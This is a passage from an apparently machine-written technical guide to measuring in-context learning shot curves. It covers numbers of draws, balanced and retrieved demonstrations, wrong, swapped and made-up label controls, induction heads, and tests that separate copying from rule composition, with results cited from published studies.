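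When choosing the number of draws, the experimenter should also consider how often the test would miss a real gain. With ten draws per point, it would miss a true gain of 2.6 points about half the time, because the measured gain would fall inside the ±2.6 range. The true gain has to be about 3.7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Tests that use the whole curve, such as a test of a fitted slope, can detect smaller gains than comparisons of two points.

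At k = 0, there are no demonstrations to draw, so this source of error disappears. But *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that prompt sensitivity is substantially higher with no demonstrations than with one, so repeats at k = 0 should vary the prompt's wording or layout. More draws do not average out error from choices that stay fixed throughout the test, such as the sampling temperature or scoring method, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes of evaluations in general.

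### Nested sets or fresh draws

The ten draws at k = 8 can be new sets or extend the ten sets from k = 4. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used nested sets in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. They shuffled each training set ten times and, for every shot count n, took the first n examples of each shuffle, so each shuffle gives a complete curve.

Nested sets usually make it easier to measure a gain. A set that starts with four unusually helpful demonstrations still contains them at k = 8, so its scores at k = 4 and k = 8 tend to be high together, and the difference between them varies less. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 4.2 points to 3.0, and ten draws give a range of about ±1.9 points instead of ±2.6. To get this benefit, the experimenter has to calculate the gain within each chain of sets and use the spread of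 the ten gains, rather than treat the scores as independent.

The same correlation can make a nested curve look more reliable than it is. One bad early demonstration can lower a chain's scores at every later shot count, producing a smooth, low curve. Scores at ten shot counts from one chain still come from a single draw of demonstrations. If a fresh set is drawn at each k, the errors are independent, so a chance bump at one shot count is unrelated to the errors at neighbouring counts, and standard significance tests apply more directly.

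If each larger nested set adds its new demonstrations at the end, every increase in the shot count also changes the last demonstration, whose label the model is biased towards predicting. The simplest remedy is to keep the sets nested but reshuffle the demonstrations at every shot count.

Either method becomes less informative when k gets close to the size of the pool. Two random draws of 800 demonstrations from a pool of 1,000 share 640 on average, so their scores will agree closely, but that agreement doesn't measure how much the curve would change with another pool.

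### Balanced or natural labels

If the experimenter draws four reviews at random from a pool that is half positive and half negative, at least three will have the same label 62.5% of the time. With 16 reviews, the chance that at least three-quarters share a label is under 8%. A model that favours the majority label in its prompt will therefore improve between k = 4 and k = 16 because lopsided prompts become rarer, even if it learns nothing more about reviews.

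Balanced prompts, with the same number of demonstrations for each label, remove this effect and are the better choice when the test set is also balanced. When it isn't, the model can't learn from them how common each label is. If 90% of a bank's messages are routine, natural draws show the model that most answers should be "routine", while balanced draws suggest that every category is equally likely. A balanced prompt can also still end in several demonstrations with the same label, so the order should be random. Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping demonstrations by label did little harm in short prompts but lowered a Llama 2 model's score by 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations and 151 labels. Random reshuffling mattered less in long prompts, at least without worked reasoning. It changed fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10.

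When demonstrations are balanced across labels, some papers use k for the number per label. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, so a 16-shot prompt for a two-label task holds 32 demonstrations. They report that a 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 71.5% at 8 shots on one such task, 83.1% at 16 and 79.8% at 32, and conclude that more demonstrations do not always help. They used five draws for each shot count, which gives a range of ±3.7 points by the rough figures above. The 11.6-point rise is well outside that range, but the 3.3-point drop is inside it.

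### Random or retrieved examples

Researchers can also pick different demonstrations for each question by retrieving the most similar examples from the pool. This can help greatly when k is small. On a dataset of bank customers' requests with 77 labels, Bertsch and colleagues found that choosing examples by word overlap instead of at random added 51.5 points with one demonstration and 4.9 with 1,500. A single random example has the right label about once in 77 tries, while a request with similar wording probably has it.

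In long prompts, careful selection seems to matter much less. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compares random examples with similar, diverse, difficult and easiest-to-hardest ones, using two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. The other methods were significantly better than random selection in only 18 of 216 comparisons. With only three runs per setting for translation and summarisation and ten for the other tasks, the tests could have missed small gains. The researchers also found no effect of order, but they compared only the average scores of three ordering rules, such as putting the most similar examples last, so individual random orders could still produce different scores.

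Random draws are the better default for a shot curve. Retrieval gives most of its help at k = 1, so the curve starts higher and looks flatter, and part of the accuracy comes from the retrieval program. The result also depends on more labelled examples than the prompt contains. Each one-shot prompt for the bank requests had one demonstration, but the retrieval program chose it from a training set of about 10,000.

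### Labels that k does not count

The number of demonstrations also leaves out any labelled data used to choose the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish tuned few-shot learning, where the experimenter picks the wording, examples or settings that score best on extra labelled data, from true few-shot learning, where the demonstrations are the only labelled data. An experimenter who tries many prompts on 500 labelled questions and reports the best one with eight demonstrations has used 508 labelled examples. Perez and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with a method that trains on all 508. Many of GPT-3's few-shot scores were tuned in this sense, because k was chosen on development data.

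They then measured how much the extra labels helped. They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on completing facts, such as a person's birthplace, with five demonstrations. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had about 12 candidate wordings on average. To keep order from affecting the comparison, they averaged over all 120 orders of the five demonstrations.

Without extra labels, the experimenter has to choose a prompt wording using only the five demonstrations. In cross-validation, the experimenter holds out one demonstration, uses the other four as the prompt, records the probability the model assigns to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this for each of the five. A second method, based on minimum description length, scores each demonstration using only those before it. Wordings chosen in these ways were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the wording that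 did best on held-out data. They closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

So a tuned score and a true few-shot score measure different things. Someone who will use one prompt for years can reasonably spend 500 labels on choosing it, but anyone who claims that the model learned a task from eight examples has to count those labels too. Li and colleagues' search for good orders, for example, used 1,000 labelled questions to arrange as few as eight demonstrations, though 250 would have been nearly as good.

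Tuning the prompt on the test set is worse, because it turns noise into apparent gains. If ten prompts are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will average about 4.6 points above the mean. An experimenter who compares one zero-shot prompt with the best of ten eight-shot prompts can therefore expect a gain of about 4.6 points even if the demonstrations are useless.

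Researchers can choose an order without further labels. Lu and colleagues had the model generate its own unlabelled test inputs, then ranked the orders by how evenly the model's answers were spread over the permitted labels. On film reviews, this raised the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% when they picked orders using real labels. The method assumes that the labels are about equally common, and it screens out prompts with a strong label bias, so the curve no longer describes a random draw. But k still counts every labelled example used to obtain the score. When a prompt is tuned with further labels, the axis of the plot doesn't include them, so the caption has to report them too, for example as eight demonstrations and 250 further labels used to order them.

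## Control runs with wrong, swapped and made-up labels

Using a fixed instruction, several layouts and repeated draws of demonstrations can show that demonstrations help by more than format and luck would explain, but not that the model used their answers. A model given sixteen labelled film reviews can learn what kind of text to expect and which labels are in use, even if it ignores which label goes with which review.

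A label control tests whether a shot curve rises because the model learns how reviews map to labels. The experimenter changes only the labels, keeping the reviews, their order and the layout the same, and plots a second curve. If it rises as much as the original, the original rise did not come from learning that mapping.

### One prompt in four versions

The table shows a prompt with four demonstrations. The last row is the question, with the answer that the experimenter counts as correct.

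| Review | True labels | Random labels | Swapped labels | Made-up labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and very funny film. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| I left after half an hour. | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Beautifully acted throughout. | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| Question: I would happily watch it again. | positive | positive | negative | foo |

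Random labels break the link between reviews and answers but leave everything else unchanged. Any remaining gain over k = 0 must come from the format, the label words or the kind of text, all of which can help the model recognise the task.

Swapped labels are applied consistently but contradict what the label words mean, so they test whether demonstrations can outweigh what the model learned in pretraining. A model that follows the demonstrations perfectly scores 0% in papers that grade against the original labels and 100% in papers that grade against the swapped ones.

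Made-up labels have no meaning of their own but are matched consistently to the classes, so a model can beat chance only by using the pairing shown in the demonstrations. It may still have little to learn, because a model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to find out that praise is labelled "foo".

When there are two possible labels, about half of the randomly assigned ones are correct by chance. At k = 1, half of the random-label prompts are identical to the true-label ones, and at k = 4, one in 16 are. The control is therefore weak at small shot counts, and each set of demonstrations needs several random assignments.

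### Do wrong labels hurt?

The best-known label controls used models from 2019 to 2023 and are now dated, but the disputes over them show which details of a control affect its result.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters. They used each with two scoring methods and counted the combinations as 12 models. The direct method, which is the usual one, compares the probability of each label given the input, while the channel method compares the probability of the input given each label. They tested most models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with five draws of 16 demonstrations. They tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six datasets, with three draws.

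Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Min and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations on nine of the datasets. Scores barely changed from eight demonstrations onwards with either correct or random labels. The gap between the two was 0.8 to 1.6 points, except on classification with four demonstrations, where it was 4.4 points.

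Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. These words were also paired with the inputs at random, unlike "foo" and "bar" above, so this run could not test whether a model can learn made-up labels. Leaving out the labels did about as badly as giving no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, their models "do not learn new tasks at test time". The models do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the format and the kind of text.

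Part of this result is a floor effect. According to the paper, several of the models using the direct method did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with true labels, so there was no benefit for wrong labels to remove.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the average hides large effects. They made a growing share of the labels wrong on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracy of two open models. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, or 31 points between all right and all wrong. When a task has two labels, random labels are right half the time, so the line predicts a loss of about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 in the earlier study. The effect varied by dataset, from a slight gain in accuracy to a loss of 0.815 points per percentage point of wrong labels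 on hate speech.

Several experimental choices explain the disagreement. Yoo and colleagues used the direct method, whereas Min and colleagues had used the channel method for many of their main results. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method makes models less sensitive to wrong labels, as do longer task descriptions and calibration. Sensitivity also rose as the number of demonstrations increased from one to 16. It tended to be lowest on datasets where the models could hardly do the task at all.

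However, the hate-speech figure overstates learning. Most items in that dataset have the same label, so making labels wrong also changes how common each label is in the prompt, and models tend to favour common labels. With balanced demonstrations, the average slope on the unbalanced datasets was 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for the other, so wrong labels still hurt performance.

### Can demonstrations outweigh what a model knows?

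Random labels give a model no consistent pattern to follow. Jerry Wei and colleagues instead used swapped and made-up labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They tested five model families on seven tasks, usually with 16 demonstrations per label and 100 test questions per dataset.

The swapped-label runs were scored against the original labels, so a lower score means the model followed the demonstrations more often. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with true labels to 22.5% with every label swapped. Reversing all its answers would have brought it down to 9.7%, so it followed the demonstrations most of the time. The lowest score in Google's PaLM family was 31%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, so the demonstrations stopped them from reliably giving the original labels but didn't get them to reliably give the swapped ones.

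Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but training may matter as much, because OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002 and the largest GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters. The PaLM models are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the version with 540 billion did much better. On easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews, even small models beat chance.

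Instruction tuning had opposite effects on the two controls. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, learned made-up labels better, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below 50% with swapped labels. A model can therefore learn a new mapping well and still not label a good film "negative" when the demonstrations do. An experimenter who runs only the swapped version could wrongly conclude that the model cannot learn from demonstrations.

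Pan and colleagues, who distinguished task recognition from task learning, plotted results for random and made-up labels together. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with up to 32 demonstrations. They used numbers, letters or symbols as the made-up labels and randomly reassigned them to the classes for every prompt, because even "0" has some association with "negative".

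With random labels, scores barely changed as demonstrations were added or models grew. The smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above guessing with eight randomly labelled demonstrations, and adding more did not help. Scores with made-up labels started lower but rose as demonstrations were added, more steeply in larger models. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with made-up labels than with random ones. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their true-label scores with 16 made-up-label demonstrations. Scores with made-up labels rose less on harder tasks, such as logical inference between sentences.

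This is the clearest evidence from the period that the two abilities respond differently to the number of demonstrations. However, the prompts with made-up labels also left out the task description, which may explain some of the gap at small k.

### An ordinary learner for comparison

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) asked whether models use labels as an ordinary learning algorithm would. Such an algorithm should depend on the labels, follow any consistent mapping from inputs to labels once it has enough examples, and weigh every example equally.

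The study got a score at every shot count from a single pass over each prompt. A model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, so in a prompt with 50 demonstrations, its prediction at the label of demonstration 21 is a 20-shot answer. The study averaged the scores over up to 500 random draws for LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks.

They also scored the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. On film reviews, random labels lowered the average log likelihood of the largest LLaMA-2 by 0.51, which means the typical probability of the correct label shrank by about 40%. A fall from 0.95 to 0.57, for example, would not change accuracy, because the correct label would still be the more probable of the two.

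By this measure, random labels hurt performance in almost every case where the model did better than guessing when given true labels. Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: they scored only the final answers, stopped at 16 demonstrations although the harm grows with more demonstrations, used mostly smaller models, and included tasks on which the models may have been close to guessing.

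Their best evidence for learning comes from a test with no wrong labels. They showed the models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one. The messages can't have been in the training data, and the models could learn each person's style only from the demonstrations. Nearly every model did better than chance, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with more demonstrations. The training data may have included other authorship tasks, but not this mapping from writing style to author.

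The models differed from an ordinary learner in the other two respects. With swapped labels, they did better than guessing but stayed less certain than with true labels, and adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling them that the labels were swapped helped when there were few demonstrations but not when there were many. The models also leaned towards whichever mapping came last after seeing equal numbers of true and swapped labels.

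Kossen and colleagues say their results contradict the claim by Wei and colleagues that large models can override prior knowledge. But both findings could hold, because Wei and colleagues asked only whether most answers flip, while Kossen and colleagues used a harder test, whether the model becomes as sure of the swapped mapping as of the true one. Kossen and colleagues also observed the plateau only up to the models' input limits, and none of the models had been trained on human feedback.

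### When one demonstration is nearly enough

If demonstrations mainly help a model recognise a task, the later ones should add little. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on eight reasoning datasets, comparing one randomly chosen demonstration with the full set, usually seven or eight. Accuracy was only 0 to 7 points lower with one demonstration, with or without worked reasoning steps.

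They attribute this to how easy the questions are. When the model saw one demonstration at a time, it answered about 58% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with at least six of the available demonstrations, and only 8% with one or none of them. This fits task recognition, but it isn't a label control, and a task with a simple mapping could also need only one example.

One of the paper's more surprising claims, that a single demonstration can beat the full set, is less well supported. For each question, Chen and colleagues used the test answer to pick a demonstration that led to the right answer. This scored about 83% on school mathematics, compared with 60% for the full set, but it amounts to making eight attempts at each question and getting credit if any succeeds.

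They also report that adding more of these "positive" demonstrations lowered accuracy on easy questions, while adding "negative" ones raised it on hard questions. By definition, a question starts at 100% with one positive demonstration and at 0% with one negative one, so any change to the prompt can only lower the first score and raise the second.

Single demonstrations also differ in how well they work. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, one-shot prompts for judging whether one text supports another mostly did best when the demonstration had the label "entailment". A one-shot score should therefore average over demonstrations with each label.

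### Label controls on newer models

The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who asked models about pictures such as a three-legged peacock, has better controls than most earlier work. For each task and shot count from 1 to 32, they chose ten sets of demonstrations in advance and used them for every question. They balanced each set across answers as far as possible and, on the main test, across ordinary and edited pictures. The gains therefore could not be due to a common label or one lucky set.

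Ten sets of demonstrations still leave some uncertainty. With 16 demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 20.7 points on counting legs, and its scores had a standard deviation of 14.6 across the sets. The 95% range around that gain is roughly ±9 points, so the gain is clearly real. On spatial relations the model gained 3.0 points, with a range of about ±3, so that improvement is doubtful.

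As a label control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers among 32 demonstrations. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% with no demonstrations to 57.5% with the shuffled ones. The smallest, with 2 billion, went from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large model evidently used the pairing of pictures and answers, while the small one seems not to have used it. However, they ran this control on plain shapes, not on the edited pictures that produced their largest gains.

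Other control runs tested the content of the demonstrations for both the edited and ordinary pictures. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at counting animal legs.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| 16 on counting animal legs | 54.4 |
| 16 on counting plain shapes | 43.5 |
| 16 on naming the colours of animals | 34.6 |
| 16 on naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2 |
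| 16 with blank images | 28.4 |

About half of the 22-point gain remained when the demonstrations showed shapes instead of animals, which suggests that much of their value came from showing the model that the task was to count. Extra text and a consistent answer format did not help by themselves, since demonstrations with blank images did worse than no demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues asked the model to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, demonstrations gave no reliable improvement. They conclude that a few examples do not reliably strengthen a weak skill.

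Results for other recent models vary. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio clips for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. The models still followed the answer format just as well, and the paper concludes that they use demonstrations mainly to identify the permitted labels and the format. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illegal advertising detection, a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

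A model's size does not reliably predict whether it will follow swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models gave the swapped label 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about what guessing would produce. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with only 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters improved on some tasks with swapped labels. The first paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this is not evidence about how the models behave, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible when there are only two labels.

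Researchers can also use swapped labels to look for prior knowledge that a zero-shot test misses. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) applied one of the two disturbances to models' activations and gave examples of each, with the names either correct or swapped. If a model had no prior knowledge of which name belonged to which disturbance, it should learn both versions equally easily. Gemma 4 31B did somewhat better with the correct names, and the paper suggests that it had a weak preference for them that did not show up without demonstrations.

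All of these results come from open models. A claim about a closed commercial model needs its own control run.

### Subtracting one curve from the other

The simplest way to use a label control is to subtract the random-label score from the true-label score at each shot count. The invented accuracies below, in per cent, illustrate this for film reviews with two equally common labels.

| Demonstrations | True labels | Random labels | Difference | Made-up labels |
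|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 68 | 66 | 2 | 53 |
| 4 | 80 | 74 | 6 | 62 |
| 16 | 86 | 70 | 16 | 78 |
| 32 | 88 | 64 | 24 | 84 |

At k = 4, accuracy with true labels is 20 points higher than at k = 0. Random labels give 14 of those points, so at most 6 seem to depend on the right pairing. Yoo and colleagues express this as a share of the gain, which they call the ground-truth label effect ratio:

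ratio = (true − random) / (true − zero-shot)

Here the ratio is 6 / 20 = 0.30 at k = 4 and 24 / 28 = 0.86 at k = 32. The second value doesn't necessarily mean that learning the mapping accounts for 86% of the gain at k = 32.

That would be wrong, because the random-label score has fallen by 10 points since k = 4. The prompt still shows the format and the label words, so the benefit of those should not have shrunk. The likelier reason is that the model has begun to take the labels seriously, and half of them are false. The difference therefore has two parts:

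true − random = (true − no information) + (no information − random)

A "no information" prompt shows the format, the labels and the kind of text but gives no evidence about which label goes with which text. If such a prompt would score 74% at k = 32, the true labels added 14 points and the random ones took away 10. The correct pairing would then explain half of the 28-point gain, not 86%. The baseline may be even higher than 74%, since false labels could already have lowered the score at k = 4.

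Subtracting random-label accuracy from true-label accuracy measures how much a model relies on the labels, and the difference can be large even when demonstrations do not improve accuracy. As an extreme example, suppose a model judges 90% of reviews correctly with no demonstrations and, when given demonstrations, adopts whichever meaning of the labels most of them support. With true labels, it scores 90% at every shot count. With an odd number of random labels, it adopts the swapped meaning half the time, scores 10% on those prompts, and averages 50%. The difference is 40 points, although adding demonstrations with true labels never raises accuracy above 90%.

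Real models show both kinds of effect. With shuffled labels, the largest Qwen3-VL scored 23.6 points below its zero-shot score, and subtracting the shuffled-label score from the correct-label score would count that whole drop as learning. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) explains that a wrong label both removes correct evidence and adds evidence for a rival answer. When 30% of the labels in the pool of examples were wrong, accuracy fell by 3.9 points if the wrong labels were spread evenly and by 7.0 points if they came from the classes most similar to the right one. Pointing every wrong label at a single rival lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than spreading them. This harm may be especially large in sentiment tasks with two labels, because there is only one possible rival.

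A difference near zero can also be misleading. A model may ignore false labels on a familiar task because it can already do the task, but still be able to learn a new mapping when a task requires one, as Flan-PaLM did with the labels "foo" and "bar".

For this reason the made-up-label curve belongs on the same plot. In the example it rises from 50% to 84%, and since the words mean nothing, the model must have used the pairing of inputs with labels. The curve should be compared with its own chance level, not directly with the other curves, because the instruction for this run can't name "positive" and "negative". Each prompt needs a fresh assignment of the made-up words to the classes, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment, so that a slight bias toward "foo" cancels out.

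For the random-label curve, shuffling the existing answers among the demonstrations is better than drawing new ones, because it keeps each label's frequency the same in both versions. Every version should use the same demonstrations in the same order, so that the experimenter can subtract the scores within each set of demonstrations and then average the differences. The zero-shot score should always appear beside the result. If the random-label curve falls below it, the wrong labels are lowering performance, and the gap between the two curves overstates how much the correct labels helped.

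The subtraction works best on an invented task with balanced labels, where the model has no prior knowledge. If every answer is a valid label, a model with no information would score at chance, and the random-label curve should stay there. A rise in that curve means there is a format effect or a flaw in the test. If it stays flat while the true-label curve rises, the improvement comes from the pairing of inputs with labels, although a model could still achieve it by copying the label of the most similar demonstration.

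## Testing whether the model inferred a rule or copied a similar example

A model can learn a new mapping from demonstrations without inferring the rule behind it, by copying the answer from the demonstration most similar to the question. Each added demonstration makes a close match more likely, so accuracy rises with the shot count whether the model infers the rule or copies.

Suppose a warehouse handles parcels in ten sizes and ten colours, and each parcel has a code made of a letter for its size and a digit for its colour. The experimenter draws demonstrations and questions at random from the 100 combinations. A pure copier answers correctly only if the same combination is among the demonstrations. A rule user works out the letters and digits separately, so it only needs to have seen that size once and that colour once, on any parcels. Their chances of a correct answer are:

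```
copier    = 1 − 0.99^k
rule user = (1 − 0.9^k)²
```

The last two columns of the table show the results when the experimenter removes the question's combination from the demonstrations. All figures are percentages.

| Demonstrations | Copier | Rule user | Copier, combination held out | Rule user, combination held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 42 | 0 | 36 |
| 20 | 18 | 77 | 0 | 72 |
| 50 | 39 | 99 | 0 | 98 |
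| 200 | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With random questions, the copier's accuracy rises to 87%, which looks like successful learning. Using made-up codes would not reveal the copying, because the copier still relies on how the demonstrations pair parcels with codes. Leaving the tested combination out of the demonstrations reveals it, and barely lowers the rule user's accuracy once there are 50 demonstrations.

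### Induction heads are not rule induction

The word "induction" has two meanings in this field. Rule induction means inferring a general rule from particular cases. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated piece of text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how such a head works. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head in an earlier layer records at every position which token came just before, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token. That position holds "sat", so the head makes "sat" more probable as the next word. In general, after A B … A, it predicts B.

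To identify these heads, the researchers show a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability. They named the heads by analogy with inductive reasoning, which infers that if B followed A once, it will probably do so again. But the head applies the same procedure to every text. In the parcel example, it could repeat a code that had already appeared, but it could not assemble a new one by itself.

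Olsson and colleagues also describe a looser version, "in-context nearest neighbors", in which the head finds something similar to A and predicts something similar to B. This is a sophisticated form of copying, and they suggest it may account for most in-context learning. Their evidence is strong for small attention-only models, where removing the heads greatly reduces in-context learning, but mainly correlational for large models.

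Their measure of in-context learning also differs from a shot curve. It uses the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

A negative score means the model predicts better late in a text than early on. At −0.5, using natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.6 times as high at the later position. The paper sometimes subtracts in the opposite order, so readers need to check the sign before comparing scores. In the paper's models, most of the improvement appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the induction heads formed.

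The score comes from ordinary documents, which contain no demonstrations or set task. Later tokens can be easier to predict because a name comes up again or the topic has become clear. Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they accepted that it "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest". A paper that reports better in-context learning on this measure has therefore not shown that the model needs fewer demonstrations or infers rules from them.

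### Does more copying mean better few-shot learning?

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads through training. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or interspersed with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other versions of the snippets repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of compute.

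On 14 standard benchmarks, the best copy-trained model was within 0.3 points of the ordinary one at every size. On 19 simple few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the copy-trained models did about as well as the ordinary ones at the two smaller sizes but clearly worse at 1 billion parameters.

The paper's abstract reports that the snippets reliably increased induction-head activity, but in the largest models the ordinary version had the earlier and higher peaks. Comparing the largest models therefore cannot show that stronger induction heads fail to improve few-shot performance. The smaller models are better evidence, because the snippets gave them earlier and slightly more widespread induction heads without a consistent few-shot gain.

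When Sabry and Belz disabled the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, the ordinary 1-billion model lost 19.5% of its score on the simple tasks, compared with 4.0% when they disabled random heads. The model trained on forward copies lost 14.5%. These heads evidently contribute to the tasks, but the measurements are noisy, since disabling random heads in the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17%. Finding induction heads in a model is therefore weak evidence of few-shot ability and no evidence that the model infers rules.

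*Illusion or Algorithm?* tests whether copying itself works like a fixed algorithm. In its simplest task, the prompt contains ten random tokens and a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again, and the model has to supply the target. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters got at least 98.6% right. The models were not reproducing memorized text, because random sequences like these cannot have been in the training data.

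Accuracy fell when the sequences contained rarer tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the correlation between accuracy and the token's position in the vocabulary was −0.76, and later tokens tend to be rarer. The paper concludes that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that works the same way on any input. The claim that it is not pure memorisation is secure, at least for copying. The results also rule out a perfect algorithm, but a model could follow a fixed procedure and still make mistakes on tokens that it represents poorly.

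Another of the paper's tasks tests rule induction more directly. Each demonstration listed four random words and then repeated one of them, always from the same position in the list. Pythia 12B was right 90.1% of the time when the rule was to copy the last word and 77.8% when it was to copy the first. For the second and third words, it scored 22.4% and 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four. Success with one rule is therefore weak evidence of success with the others, even though all four are equally easy to state.

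*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal signal that determines which task a model performs. With three to ten demonstrations, this signal was close to a weighted sum of the signals from each demonstration alone. When some demonstrations fitted two possible rules, the models gave more weight to those that fitted only one. This is evidence that models combine information from several demonstrations rather than always relying on a single match, but they could do this by averaging over similar examples without inferring a rule.

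### A test in which copying gives a different answer

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task that separates copying from following the rule. Each prompt defines endings for invented words. It gives an ending for each of four values, shows three of the four possible combinations, and asks for the fourth. One of their items looks like this:

| Line in the prompt | What it shows |
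|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | The ending for "small" |
| big trum = trum-or | The ending for "big" |
| one fen = fen-um | The ending for "one" |
| many pab = pab-nak | The ending for "many" |
| small one gib = gib-il-um | A combination |
| small many vok = vok-il-nak | A combination |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | The combination that a copier would reuse |
| big many wug = ? | The question |

A model that follows the rule outputs "wug-or-nak", while one that reuses the endings of "big one" outputs "wug-or-um". Each full prompt contained 14 demonstrations in shuffled order, two of each kind. Every prompt had new words and newly assigned endings, so the model could not have learned the answer in training.

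The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers by calculating the copied answer's share of their total. They also measured how often the correct answer ranked first among the four possible combinations of endings, where guessing would give 25%, and how often the model wrote the correct answer without being given any candidates. The table gives all three measures as percentages.

| Model | Copied answer's share | Correct answer ranked first | Correct answer written |
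|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 91 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 83 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia 12B | 80 | 7 | 3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 73 | 12 | 5 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58 | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50 | 34 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49 | 17 | 4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21 | 69 | 30 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16 | 79 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 83 | 57 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 | 84 | 54 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9 | 86 | 43 |
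| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 95 | 72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 99 | 80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 100 | 93 |

Six models mostly copied, assigning the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability. Eight mostly composed the correct answer from the two endings, assigning the copied answer 30% or less, and three fell in between. The copying models ranked the correct answer first far less often than random guessing would, so they were consistently following the wrong strategy. An accuracy score alone would not reveal this.

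Model size alone does not explain why some models copied and others composed, since Pythia 12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B composed. Larger models composed more within the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, but the Pythia models showed no such trend. Training data may matter more, as the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than most newer models.

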